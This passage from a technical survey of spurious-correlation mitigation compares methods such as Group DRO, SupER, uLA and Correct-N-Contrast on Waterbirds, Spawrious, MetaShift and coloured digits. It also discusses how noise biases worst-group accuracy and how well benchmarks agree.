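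In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine a Waterbirds training set with only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The images and labels would be the same if the task were to classify the background, so a learner can't determine from the data alone which feature to use.

(These are not the Liu and colleagues who named the four patterns, who appear below as Liu, Zhang and colleagues.)

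### Which gaps the filled cells can close

If some of the conflicting cells are filled, they may make up for the empty ones. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, work out when this is possible. They assume that the images of a group have a distribution of the form

$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\, e^{-E_1(x,y) - E_2(x,a)}$$

where *E*<sub>1</sub> measures how badly the image fits the label, *E*<sub>2</sub> measures how badly it fits the attribute value, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This resembles the earlier assumption that a score is a label part plus an attribute part.

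Suppose that only waterbirds on land are missing. Their two terms can be put together from the other three groups:

$$\text{(waterbird, land)} = \text{(waterbird, water)} - \text{(landbird, water)} + \text{(landbird, land)}$$

The terms for "landbird" and "water" cancel because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of groups built this way, with coefficients that add up to 1, the *discrete affine hull* of the training groups. They prove that if a model of this form fits the training groups perfectly, it is also right for every group in the hull, and that no such guarantee is possible outside it.

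With one label and one attribute, you can check whether a missing combination is in the hull by drawing a line between each label and attribute value whose cell has training images. It follows from the definition that the combination is in the hull if and only if a chain of lines connects its label to its attribute value. The emptied toy tables all split into separate blocks, so all their missing cells are outside the hull.

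| Emptied toy table | Filled cells | Missing cells | Separate blocks | Further cells needed to join them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Many-to-one | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| One-to-many | 5 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Many-to-many | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The many-to-many table needs the fewest new combinations. Collecting blue 0s would join its two blocks and bring the other seven missing cells into the hull.

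Whether the theorem helps with a "many-to-many" table depends on how the term is defined. In the earlier table of three digits with overlapping pairs of colours, the colours link all the digits, so the theorem covers the three missing cells. The tables that meet the stricter definition used by Lynch's group are exactly the ones where the theorem does not help.

Mahajan and colleagues derive a form of prior adjustment from the theorem. The network gives each filled group a score made up of a label part, an attribute part, the log of the group's prior and a learned offset. The loss compares only filled groups, which avoids taking the log of a zero prior. After training, they replace the training priors with equal ones, calculate offsets for the missing groups and include those groups in the predictions. The guarantee assumes a perfect fit, though, and a network could memorise ten blue 0s even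 though they would satisfy the theorem.

### Spawrious: dog breeds on swapped backgrounds

The main test bed for missing combinations is Spawrious, a collection of dog pictures by Lynch and colleagues. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to create pictures of four breeds against six backgrounds. They then captioned the pictures with a second model and kept only those whose captions had the right keywords, such as "dog". The remaining images, about 152,000, form six datasets, with easy, medium and hard versions of both the one-to-one and the many-to-many pattern.

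Each dataset comes with two training environments, which Liu, Liu and colleagues merge. The table below gives their counts for the easy versions. "Test" marks a combination that occurs only at test time, and a dash marks one that never occurs.

*One-to-one, easy*

| Breed | Desert | Jungle | Snow | Dirt | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | **5,828** | – | – | test | 508 |
| Dachshund | – | **5,828** | test | – | 508 |
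| Corgi | – | test | **5,828** | – | 508 |
| Labrador | test | – | – | **5,828** | 508 |

*Many-to-many, easy*

| Breed | Desert | Mountain | Jungle | Dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | **3,168** | **3,168** | test | test |
| Dachshund | **3,168** | **3,168** | test | test |
| Corgi | test | test | **3,168** | **3,168** |
| Labrador | test | test | **3,168** | **3,168** |

In both patterns, all the test groups are missing from training, but only the first table has a background, the beach, that appears with every breed. Each beach cell holds exactly its expected count of 508, so the beach is not tied to any breed and the table is still one-to-one. The beach does connect the breeds, though. For example, a bulldog on dirt is a bulldog on the beach, minus a Labrador on the beach, plus a Labrador on dirt. The many-to-many table has no background that connects its two blocks.

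In both tables, a classifier that used shape only when the background didn't determine the breed would get every training image right and every test image wrong. In the one-to-one table, it would still have to tell all four breeds apart on the beach. In the many-to-many table, it would only have to tell bulldogs from dachshunds and corgis from Labradors. Du's network learned to tell animals from vehicles but not cats from dogs, which suggests that a classifier trained on the many-to-many table may learn only those two distinctions.

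Oddly, the test set of the medium one-to-one version includes corgis on snow, although no training image of any breed has snow. The background itself is new, not just its combination with corgis, so no chain of combinations seen in training leads to it.

Lynch and colleagues found that a plainly trained network tends to mistake a dog for a breed that appeared on the same background in training. In the hard one-to-one version, dachshunds appear on snow at test time, and the most common error is to label them as Labradors, which appeared on snow in training. The network also labels bulldogs on mountains as dachshunds, which appeared on mountains in training. In the hard many-to-many version, it labels bulldogs on snow as Labradors, one of the two breeds that appeared on snow in training, along with corgis.

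### Worst-group accuracy on Spawrious

Liu, Liu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on all six datasets with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. In their table, "upweighting" means giving rare groups more weight. Correct-N-Contrast, from Zhang's group, uses a first network to find images with the same label but different spurious features, then trains a second network to give those images similar features.

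| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.4% | 63.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| Upweighting | 87.4% | 67.9% | 75.9% | 72.9% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.7% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 74.3% | 55.7% | 49.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 79.1% | 64.3% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 58.7% | 54.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 90.0% | 73.5% | 81.3% | 82.8% | 62.5% | 78.7% |
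| SupER | 82.7% | 80.3% | 83.8% | 87.4% | 83.4% | 79.9% |

Upweighting raises one-to-one accuracy by between 4.5 and 9 points. The inverse-size formula gives each beach image a weight of 6.2 and every other image 0.54, so beach images make up 8% of the dataset but half of the total weight. On the many-to-many datasets, the accuracies and standard deviations are identical with and without upweighting. All eight groups have 3,168 images, so every weight is 1 and upweighting is the same as unweighted training. The figures are probably from the same runs.

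Group DRO can still shift weight between groups of equal size, because it sets the weights from each group's loss, but this gains at most 3 points on many-to-many. Retraining the last layer gains 3 to 6 points. Such small gains suggest that the retraining used training images, which include no bulldogs on dirt or jungle, so balancing them can't add those combinations.

Correct-N-Contrast does much better, with a gain of 28 points on the hard many-to-many version. The gain on the other two many-to-many versions was about 10 points, so its size is hard to predict. These results don't contradict the theorem. It rules out a guarantee of correct predictions outside the hull, but a network can still be correct there. A network may happen to rely more on the dog than on the background, and a change in training can strengthen that tendency.

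SupER is the paper's own method, and it brings in knowledge from outside the table, namely that the task is about dogs. It works as follows:

1. CLIP, the network pretrained on captioned images, compares each picture with the phrase "a dog", and the method maps which regions drive the match.
2. An encoder divides its features into two sets, each with its own classifier. Training pushes one classifier to rely on the dog region and the other on the rest of the picture.
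3. At test time, only the classifier for the dog region makes predictions.

The phrase is the same for all four breeds, so it gives no information about any picture's label. But it has to be reasonably specific. Worst-group accuracy was 4.8 points lower on average with "animal" in place of "dog".

SupER needs no group labels, but these labels help more when the rare groups occur in training. In SpuCo Dogs, which has small and big dogs indoors and outdoors, each rare group has 500 training images. Upweighting, which uses group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 69.7% for SupER and 54.5% for plain training.

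All the Spawrious figures are somewhat optimistic, because Liu, Liu and colleagues set aside a tenth of each test group for validation, about 317 images, and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on those images was highest. This requires images of the combinations missing from training, such as bulldogs on dirt, and anyone who had 317 of those could add them to the training set.

### Is many-to-many harder than one-to-one?

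With plain training, worst-group accuracy in that table averages 71.0% over the one-to-one versions and 58.8% over the many-to-many ones. It would be easy to conclude that the many-to-many pattern is the harder of the two, but *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* found the opposite. Its method, ULE, trains two networks side by side. The second learns the labels while trying to make its predictions sensitive to different features from the first, on the theory that the first will have picked up the spurious ones. The paper reports these worst-group accuracies:

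| Method and network | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, ResNet-18 | 66.2% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 73.8% | 58.9% | 54.9% |
| ULE, ResNet-18 | 79.4% | 61.4% | 56.3% | 82.8% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| ULE, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 54.5% | 66.4% | 87.7% | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| ULE, ViT-H-14 | 90.6% | 89.3% | 85.6% | 94.6% | 88.9% | 90.0% |

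Plain training averages 50.5% on one-to-one and 62.5% on many-to-many here, a gap of 12 points in the other direction. The networks differ in size, but a more likely cause is that the ULE experiments trained only the last layer, on fixed pretrained features. Those features keep whatever information they had for telling bulldogs from corgis. A network that trains all its layers on the many-to-many data can lose that information, because training never requires it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

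The last row also shows how much the pretrained features matter. The ViT-H-14, a far larger network with much more extensive pretraining, stays above 85% on every version.

Even within the results of Liu, Liu and colleagues, whether many-to-many or one-to-one is harder depends on the measure. With plain training on the easy versions, many-to-many had higher average accuracy than one-to-one (89.5% against 85.5%) but lower worst-group accuracy (72.9% against 78.4%). Lynch and colleagues, who report only averages, also found higher accuracy on many-to-many at that level (83.8% against 77.5%).

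Part of the disagreement arises because one-to-one has four test groups and many-to-many has eight. The lowest of eight accuracies tends to be lower than the lowest of four. If group accuracies followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of eight would be about 4 points below the lowest of four on average, which is a third of the 12-point gap. The accuracies of the many-to-many groups also varied more, especially in the medium and hard versions.

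The difficulty levels aren't comparable between patterns. For each pattern, Lynch's group ran 20 random trials and chose the background assignments by how badly a plainly trained classifier did on them. They offer no theoretical reason for the differences in difficulty. "Hard" means hard among the assignments they tried for that pattern, and with other backgrounds the order of the two patterns might change.

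There is some confusion about which backgrounds belong to which level, too. The two papers agree on the one-to-one versions, but not on the many-to-many ones:

| Backgrounds of bulldogs and dachshunds in training | Level in Lynch's table | Level in the table of Liu, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt and jungle | Easy | Hard |
| Desert and mountain | Medium | Easy |
| Beach and snow | Hard | Medium |

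Lynch's table probably has the wrong labels. Lynch's example from the hard version has Labradors on snow in training, which matches the other paper's assignment and contradicts the table. Results by level are therefore likely comparable between the papers, but anyone who rebuilds the data from Lynch's table would get the levels in a different order.

Results also depend on how the settings are chosen. Lynch's group chose them by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. Every method scored 98% to 99% on those images, so the scores were a poor guide to performance on the missing combinations. With plain training on the medium many-to-many version, Lynch's group got an average accuracy of 53.1%, while Liu, Liu and colleagues, who used validation images from the test groups, got 74.5%. Other differences in training may account for some of that gap.

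These experiments don't settle whether many-to-many is harder in general. It is clearer that group weights help when a shared background connects the breeds and cannot help when the data consist of equal, separate blocks.

### Waterbirds without the exceptions

Waterbirds-100% is a version of the one-to-one Waterbirds dataset with no rare groups in training. Its training set has only 1,101 waterbirds on water and 3,694 landbirds on land, while its test set has all four groups. Liu, Liu and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy on this version and the ordinary one, in which 240 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

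| Method | 240 conflicting images | None |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Upweighting | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 86.5% | 62.1% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Plain training, backgrounds removed | 85.6% | 83.0% |

Removing 5% of the images leaves only two groups and raises upweighting's worst-group error by 33 points. Upweighting still beats plain training by 10 points because it corrects the shortage of waterbirds. With only one group per class, the group weights are the same as class weights, 2.18 for a waterbird and 0.65 for a landbird, so they don't weaken the link between bird type and background.

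The last row comes from networks trained and tested on the birds alone. Like Kirichenko's result for birds on plain grey, their 83.0% shows that the background causes most of the loss in accuracy. SupER comes within about 3 points of 83.0%. CLIP doesn't fully explain SupER's result, because when Liu, Liu and colleagues used CLIP as the classifier, its worst-group accuracy was 47.9% without further training and 48.8% with it.

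Results are similar for coloured digits with a perfect correlation. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* trained small networks on ten digits, each always in its own colour. Plain training scored 100% on a test set with the same colours but 21% on ordinary uncoloured digits, where the paper's method, ULE, scored 40%. These are overall accuracies, and the test removes the colours instead of swapping them, so accuracy on digits with conflicting colours could be lower.

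### MetaShift: cats and dogs in an unfamiliar setting

MetaShift is a one-to-many case with real photographs. In the version Liu, Liu and colleagues use, the training cats are always on a sofa or a bed, and the dogs are in two settings, which differ across four subsets. The test photographs show cats or dogs with a shelf. The distance *d* is from the dogs' training settings to dogs with a shelf, and the last three columns give worst-group accuracy.

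| Dogs' training settings | *d* | Plain training | Correct-N-Contrast | SupER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, bed | 0.44 | 78.8% | 81.1% | 79.8% |
| Bag, box | 0.71 | 75.8% | 71.4% | 78.4% |
| Bench, bike | 1.12 | 61.9% | 65.4% | 77.6% |
| Boat, surfboard | 1.43 | 52.6% | 49.6% | 71.4% |

In the last three subsets, each animal has two settings that the other never has. The first of these subsets is less clear-cut because both animals appear on beds. But the 380 cats on beds exceed their expected count of 326, and the 244 dogs fall below theirs, so beds are correlated with cats only and the pattern is still one-to-many.

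A shelf is not strictly a missing combination, because the training data show no animal with one. A classifier that relies on the setting has to judge a shelf by its resemblance to the settings in training, and a shelf looks more like a bedroom than like a boat. Such a classifier should therefore make its errors on the dogs. The paper doesn't list the accuracy of each group, but in the boat and surfboard subset, the average (69.2%) and the variance between groups are consistent only with accuracies of about 91% for cats and 52.6% for dogs. The cats' training pictures are the same in all four subsets, so the decline comes from changing the dogs' pictures alone.

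The test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, and some of the differences in the first two rows are within the variation between runs. SupER's 19-point advantage over plain training in the last row is larger than that variation.

### Unseen shapes and colours

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested prior adjustment on missing combinations, using photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object. The task is to name the object's shape. There are six colours, and each shape appears in training with only two, three, four or five of them. The test set has every combination in equal numbers.

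Their method, uLA, doesn't need recorded colours:

1. A network learns features from the training images without any labels, by recognising altered versions of the same picture. This is a form of *self-supervised learning*.
2. With these features fixed, a simple linear classifier learns to predict the shape. It tends to follow the colour, so it takes the place of the biased network in the method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues.
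3. Its predictions supply the estimated priors, and a second network, which starts from the same features, trains with the adjusted loss.

The results below are group-balanced accuracies, not worst-group accuracies. The logit correction is the one from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, without image blending. The last row is the lowest accuracy uLA could have on the combinations missing from training, calculated from the row above by assuming that uLA got every combination seen in training right.

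| | 2 colours per shape | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Plain training | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO, recorded colours | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| Logit correction | 31.3% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 94.6% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| uLA, missing combinations only (at least) | 39% | 61% | 73% | 88% |

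With plain training, accuracy is close to the share of combinations that appear in training. A classifier would get that result if it recognised all of those combinations and hardly any of the missing ones, and its worst-group accuracy would then be near zero. Recording the colours doesn't help Group DRO, because the missing combinations have no training examples to give more weight.

The affine hull doesn't explain these failures. With four of the six colours per shape, any two shapes share at least two colours, so chains of filled cells lead to every missing combination and place it in the hull. Ordinary networks still don't use these chains. A model of the right form could infer any combination in the hull from the training data, but a standard classifier doesn't have that form built in.

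The logit correction helps only when each shape lacks just one colour, where it beats plain training by 11 points. With four colours it is 10 points behind, although both methods' results varied by 5 points or more between runs. It may do badly because its usual version assumes a one-to-one pattern, while every shape here has several colours.

uLA improves on plain training at every level, but the adjustment is not the main reason. In a separate comparison, Tsirigotis and colleagues trained networks with and without the self-supervised features, and with plain, estimated and true-colour versions of the loss. On this task they attribute the gain over the other methods to the features. Estimated priors also did much worse than priors based on the true colours, and they conclude that inferring the attribute is still an open problem when combinations are missing.

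Results on ordinary benchmarks are very different. On CelebA, where every group has training images, estimated and true attributes gave similar results. uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5% on CelebA and 86.1% on Waterbirds without using attribute labels, even for validation. These scores are 1.6 and 4.4 points below those of logit correction, which used attribute labels for validation.

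## Checking the corrected classifier group by group

A correction has worked if the groups that the classifier got wrong after plain training now have error rates nearly as low as the others. Checking this requires test images in every cell of the label-by-attribute table, including cells that were empty in training. With coloured digits, the tester can paint the same test images in every colour, so harder handwriting can't explain a gap between two cells in the same row. With photographs, someone has to find or stage the rare combinations, and there may be few. In one of Delzer and Bender's CelebA test sets, only 165 of 20,260 images belonged to the rarest group.

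A report of the results should give the full table of group accuracies first, then worst-group accuracy, then group-balanced accuracy, because a reader can calculate the last two from the table but can't recover the table from them. Listing the wrong labels the classifier predicted also helps identify the fault, since different faults lead to different wrong labels.

### Reading the errors

The invented results below are for a corrected classifier on the many-to-one toy data, where 0 and 1 are mostly red, 2 is mostly blue and 3 is mostly yellow. Each group has 100 test images.

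| Group | Correct | Called 0 | Called 1 | Called 2 | Called 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 84 | – | **14** | 1 | 1 |
| Red 1 | 85 | **13** | – | 1 | 1 |
| Red 2 | 93 | 3 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Red 3 | 92 | 3 | 3 | 2 | – |
| Blue 0 | 70 | – | 4 | **25** | 1 |
| Blue 1 | 72 | 3 | – | **24** | 1 |
| Blue 2 | 97 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Blue 3 | 68 | 1 | 2 | **29** | – |
| Yellow 0 | 94 | – | 3 | 1 | 2 |
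| Yellow 1 | 93 | 3 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Yellow 2 | 92 | 2 | 2 | – | 4 |
| Yellow 3 | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

Worst-group accuracy is 68% and balanced accuracy is 86.4%. Neither number reveals that the classifier has two unrelated faults.

The classifier labels about a quarter of the blue 0s, 1s and 3s as 2, the digit tied to blue, but it labels almost no red or yellow images as 2. It is still using blue to predict 2. When errors occur throughout a colour's column and the wrong predictions are the digit tied to that colour, the correction was too weak for that colour.

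The classifier also confuses red 0s with red 1s. Red is no more associated with one digit than the other, so the original correlation can't be the cause. Similar shapes don't explain it either, because the classifier confuses 0s with 1s only 3 or 4 times in 100 when they are blue or yellow. A wrong attribute map explains the errors better, because it adds an unnecessary margin between 0 and 1 only for red images. This inference isn't certain, since the network uses the same features for every colour and the margin could also affect other colours. Retraining with the correct map would test this explanation.

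The direction of the errors also matters. A needless margin causes errors in both directions, but if red 0s had outnumbered red 1s ten to one in training and nothing had corrected for it, most of the errors would be red 1s called 0.

Many-to-many tables can be read in the same way, one shared colour at a time. In a one-to-one table no two digits share a colour, so a confusion that is equally common in every colour suggests that the digits' shapes are the cause. In a one-to-many table, a useful comparison is between the two colours of the same digit. In the earlier example with 800 red 0s and 170 green 0s, the merged margin is too small for red and too large for green, so the classifier would tend to label red 1s as 0 and green 0s as other digits.

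### The lowest of many noisy numbers

Suppose a classifier is truly 90% accurate in every group, and the tester has 100 images of each. The measured accuracy of one group then has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the minimum is always the unluckiest group. If *X* is the number of correct answers in a group of *n* images, the expected minimum over *G* groups is

$$E[\min] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(X \ge k)^G$$

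The table shows the result for several numbers of groups, first with 100 images per group and then with 10,000 test images, the size of the MNIST test set, divided equally among the groups.

| Groups | Example | 100 images per group | 10,000 images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two labels, two attribute values | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| 12 | Many-to-one toy table | 84.9% | 88.3% |
| 16 | One-to-one and many-to-many toy tables | 84.4% | 87.8% |
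| 20 | One-to-many toy table | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| 100 | Ten digits, ten colours | 81.8% | 81.8% |

This bias differs by less than a point across the three sizes of toy table, so it can't explain a large gap between patterns with the same number of labels. It matters much more in comparisons between a two-label benchmark and the ten-digit data. A classifier with 82% worst-group accuracy on the ten-digit data may be as even across groups as one with 89% on the two-label benchmark.

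The bias is largest when all groups are equally accurate, as they are in this calculation. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured it on real data. They tested prompts for classifying text with language models, and scored each group by its accuracy averaged over the two classes. On CivilComments, with eight groups, the lowest-scoring group stayed the same in only 47% of random resamples of the test set, and the minimum was about 1.3 points too low. On MultiNLI, with ten genres as groups, the lowest-scoring group stayed the same in 91% of resamples, and the bias was only 0.1 points.

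A good correction brings the groups closer together, so this bias should affect the corrected classifier more than the plain one, making the measured improvement slightly too small. Trying many versions and reporting the best makes the measured improvement too large. The best of 36 instructions on CivilComments raised the minimum by 1.9 points, but Marchenko and Somov calculate that luck alone would produce a gain of 2.7 points.

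More groups also make real gains harder to detect. In another experiment, Marchenko and Somov kept the same MultiNLI examples and predictions but divided them at random into more and more groups. The number of instructions with a statistically significant gain fell from 17 of 22 with a single group to none with ten groups.

### Steadier estimates

Each group's accuracy should be reported with a confidence interval. For 82 correct answers out of 100, the standard Wilson formula gives a 95% interval from 73% to 88%. That interval is valid for a group chosen in advance, so it does not rule out a true accuracy of 90% for a group picked because it scored lowest. If 100 groups with 100 test examples each all have a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest measured accuracy will be 82% or less in 63% of test sets. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only when the lowest is 78% or less.

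If a classifier gets all 10 images in a small cell right, the simplest interval (the Wald interval) has zero width, while Wilson's extends down to 72%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that Wald tests can be overconfident in this situation and proposes a Bayesian test for small subgroups.

Testing more images per group reduces the downward bias in the lowest measured accuracy. Four times as many images would halve the standard deviation of each group's measured accuracy and raise the expected minimum over 100 groups from about 82% to 86%. If more images aren't available, the tester can use half of the test set to find the weakest group and the other half to measure it. The second measurement has no downward bias for that group, although its interval is wider.

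Repeated training runs address a different source of noise. In the coloured-digit experiments of *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy with resampling was 0.3 points at a correlation of 80% and 10 points at 99%, so a single run at 99% gives little information about worst-group accuracy. But averaging over runs doesn't remove the noise from the choice of test images if every run uses the same ones.

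Averaging over runs before or after finding the worst group also changes the result. Suppose two groups score 80% and 90% in one run and 90% and 80% in the next. The average of the two minima is 80%, but the minimum of the two group averages is 85%. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) finds the worst group within each run before averaging, and notes that the result differs from the worst of the group averages in its tables. The average of the minima describes a typical single classifier, while the minimum of the averages is better for finding a group that is weak in every run.

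It also helps to track the group that was worst before the correction. In Marchenko and Somov's test on six languages, one instruction raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the weakest language, by 6.1 points. The lowest accuracy across the six languages rose by only 2.4 points, because accuracy on German fell and became the new minimum.

### Choosing settings without group labels

Many methods that train without group labels still use them in validation, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* places Correct-N-Contrast and last-layer retraining among these methods. Just Train Twice is another such method. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the images the first misclassified.

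Idrissi and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy when those validation labels are missing and models are selected by average validation accuracy instead. The figures are averages over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and the last column is calculated from the reported drops.

| Method | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
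| Plain training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Without validation labels, Just Train Twice falls below plain training, and subsampling overtakes Group DRO. Most of these drops are larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the first column.

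The drop in worst-group accuracy from validating without group labels can be much smaller if the validation images are already balanced. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 90.9% with group labels for validation and 89.3% without. The backgrounds in that validation set are evenly mixed, so average accuracy there already gives weight to the rare groups, but building such a set requires knowing the backgrounds.

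Group labels aren't enough if some groups have very few images. Delzer and Bender deliberately used only 200 validation images, with two in each rare group. A classifier can then score only 0%, 50% or 100% on a rare group. On two images, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% beats one with 60% only about 55% of the time, and mostly ties otherwise. In one of their experiments, on smiling faces with a watermark as the nuisance attribute, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with guessed ones. More accurate labels should not lower accuracy, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the two-image validation groups.

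With many groups, the minimum becomes useless sooner. If a classifier were 90% accurate on each of 100 groups, with two validation images per group, its lowest validation accuracy would be 0% in 63% of cases and 50% in nearly all the rest. Balanced accuracy, the mean over the groups, would have a standard deviation of only 2 points, so it is the better guide here even for someone who cares about the worst group.

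*ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports a similar effect. With 26,000 training examples, choosing settings by worst-group loss lowered worst-group loss, but with 260 it could do worse than choosing by total loss. The paper recommends using total loss when validation data are scarce. That advice is risky under a strong spurious correlation, because rare groups contribute little to total loss. Idrissi's results show how much worst-group error can rise as a result.

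Tsirigotis and colleagues use the predictions of their biased network in place of the missing attribute. They sort the validation images into cells by true label and predicted label, and the score is the mean accuracy over the cells, or the minimum if there are few classes. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, the correlation between this score and balanced test accuracy was 0.82 when the biased network was a linear layer on self-supervised features, and 0.69 when it was an ordinary network trained end to end. The ordinary network can fit the training data completely, and its predictions then no longer separate the groups.

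This score treats each predicted label as a separate attribute value, which suits a one-to-one pattern. In the many-to-one toy table, a red 0 that the biased network misclassifies as a 1 would be placed in a cell meant for conflicting images. The score would still include the real conflicting images but would also give extra weight to some aligned ones.

If the validation images come from the same source as the training images, no validation score helps with combinations that have no training images. Tsirigotis and colleagues note that in the robot-arm experiments, using attribute labels to choose settings gave no method an advantage, because the validation set was missing the same combinations of shape and colour as the training set.

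### When benchmarks disagree

Benchmarks often rank methods differently, so someone without enough data to compare methods may choose badly by picking the one that did best on a published benchmark. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun compared the worst-group accuracies of 22 methods that *Change is Hard* had tested on many datasets. Accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another image benchmark. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++.

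The paper sets three conditions for a useful benchmark. Plain training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree most with others of similar difficulty. The measure of difficulty compares a plain model with one trained on inverse-size weights, by the probability each gives to the correct labels in the worst test group:

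$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{plain model})}$$

A high *K* means that the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI.

MultiNLI failed the third condition, which is a problem for anyone looking for a many-to-one benchmark. But that verdict may be too harsh, because it seems to depend on comparing *K* values between image and text models, which Bell and colleagues say are not comparable.

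They advise calculating *K* for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one. They compared the results with those from using the method with the best average over all benchmarks (Group DRO) or over only the valid ones (resampling). The figures are worst-group accuracies.

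| New problem | Closest benchmark | Its best method | Group DRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | **87.41%** | 87.22% | 85.37% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 73.95% | 71.82% | **74.21%** |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 88.52% | **89.46%** | 88.16% |
| Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | **71.09%** | 70.83% | 70.99% |
| MetaShift | Coloured MNIST | 72.31% | 75.90% | **80.00%** |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | **35.56%** | 33.33% | **35.56%** |
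| Waterbirds | Citybirds | **86.68%** | 84.79% | 85.57% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | **59.25%** | 58.65% | 58.81% |

The closest-benchmark rule gave the best or equal best result in five of eight cases. That count overstates the support for the rule, because several of the wins are by less than half a point, and Citybirds is an easy match for Waterbirds, since it is a copy with city and country backgrounds. Because of a large loss on MetaShift, the rule is on average half a point worse than always using resampling. *K* also contains no information about the pattern. It seems sensible to look first for a benchmark with the same pattern and then for a similar *K*, but nobody appears to have tested that.

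Nobody seems to have replied directly to the paper or repeated its test in a later study. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same idea, that benchmarks of the same thing should agree, to 56 general AI benchmarks, not to spurious correlations.

Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison shows the same kind of disagreement. Across nine datasets, all with two labels and two attribute values, four of the five methods had the highest worst-group accuracy at least once. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation came first most often, on four datasets. It alters images until the classifier changes its answer, then adds the altered images to the training set if their true label has not changed. On one version of the smiling faces, it came first by raising worst-group accuracy from the uncorrected network's 1.0% to 84.4%. On one version of a tumour dataset, it came last with 36.2%, below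 the uncorrected network's 42.1%. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since they corrected only one trained network per dataset and most of the methods relied on the two-image validation groups.
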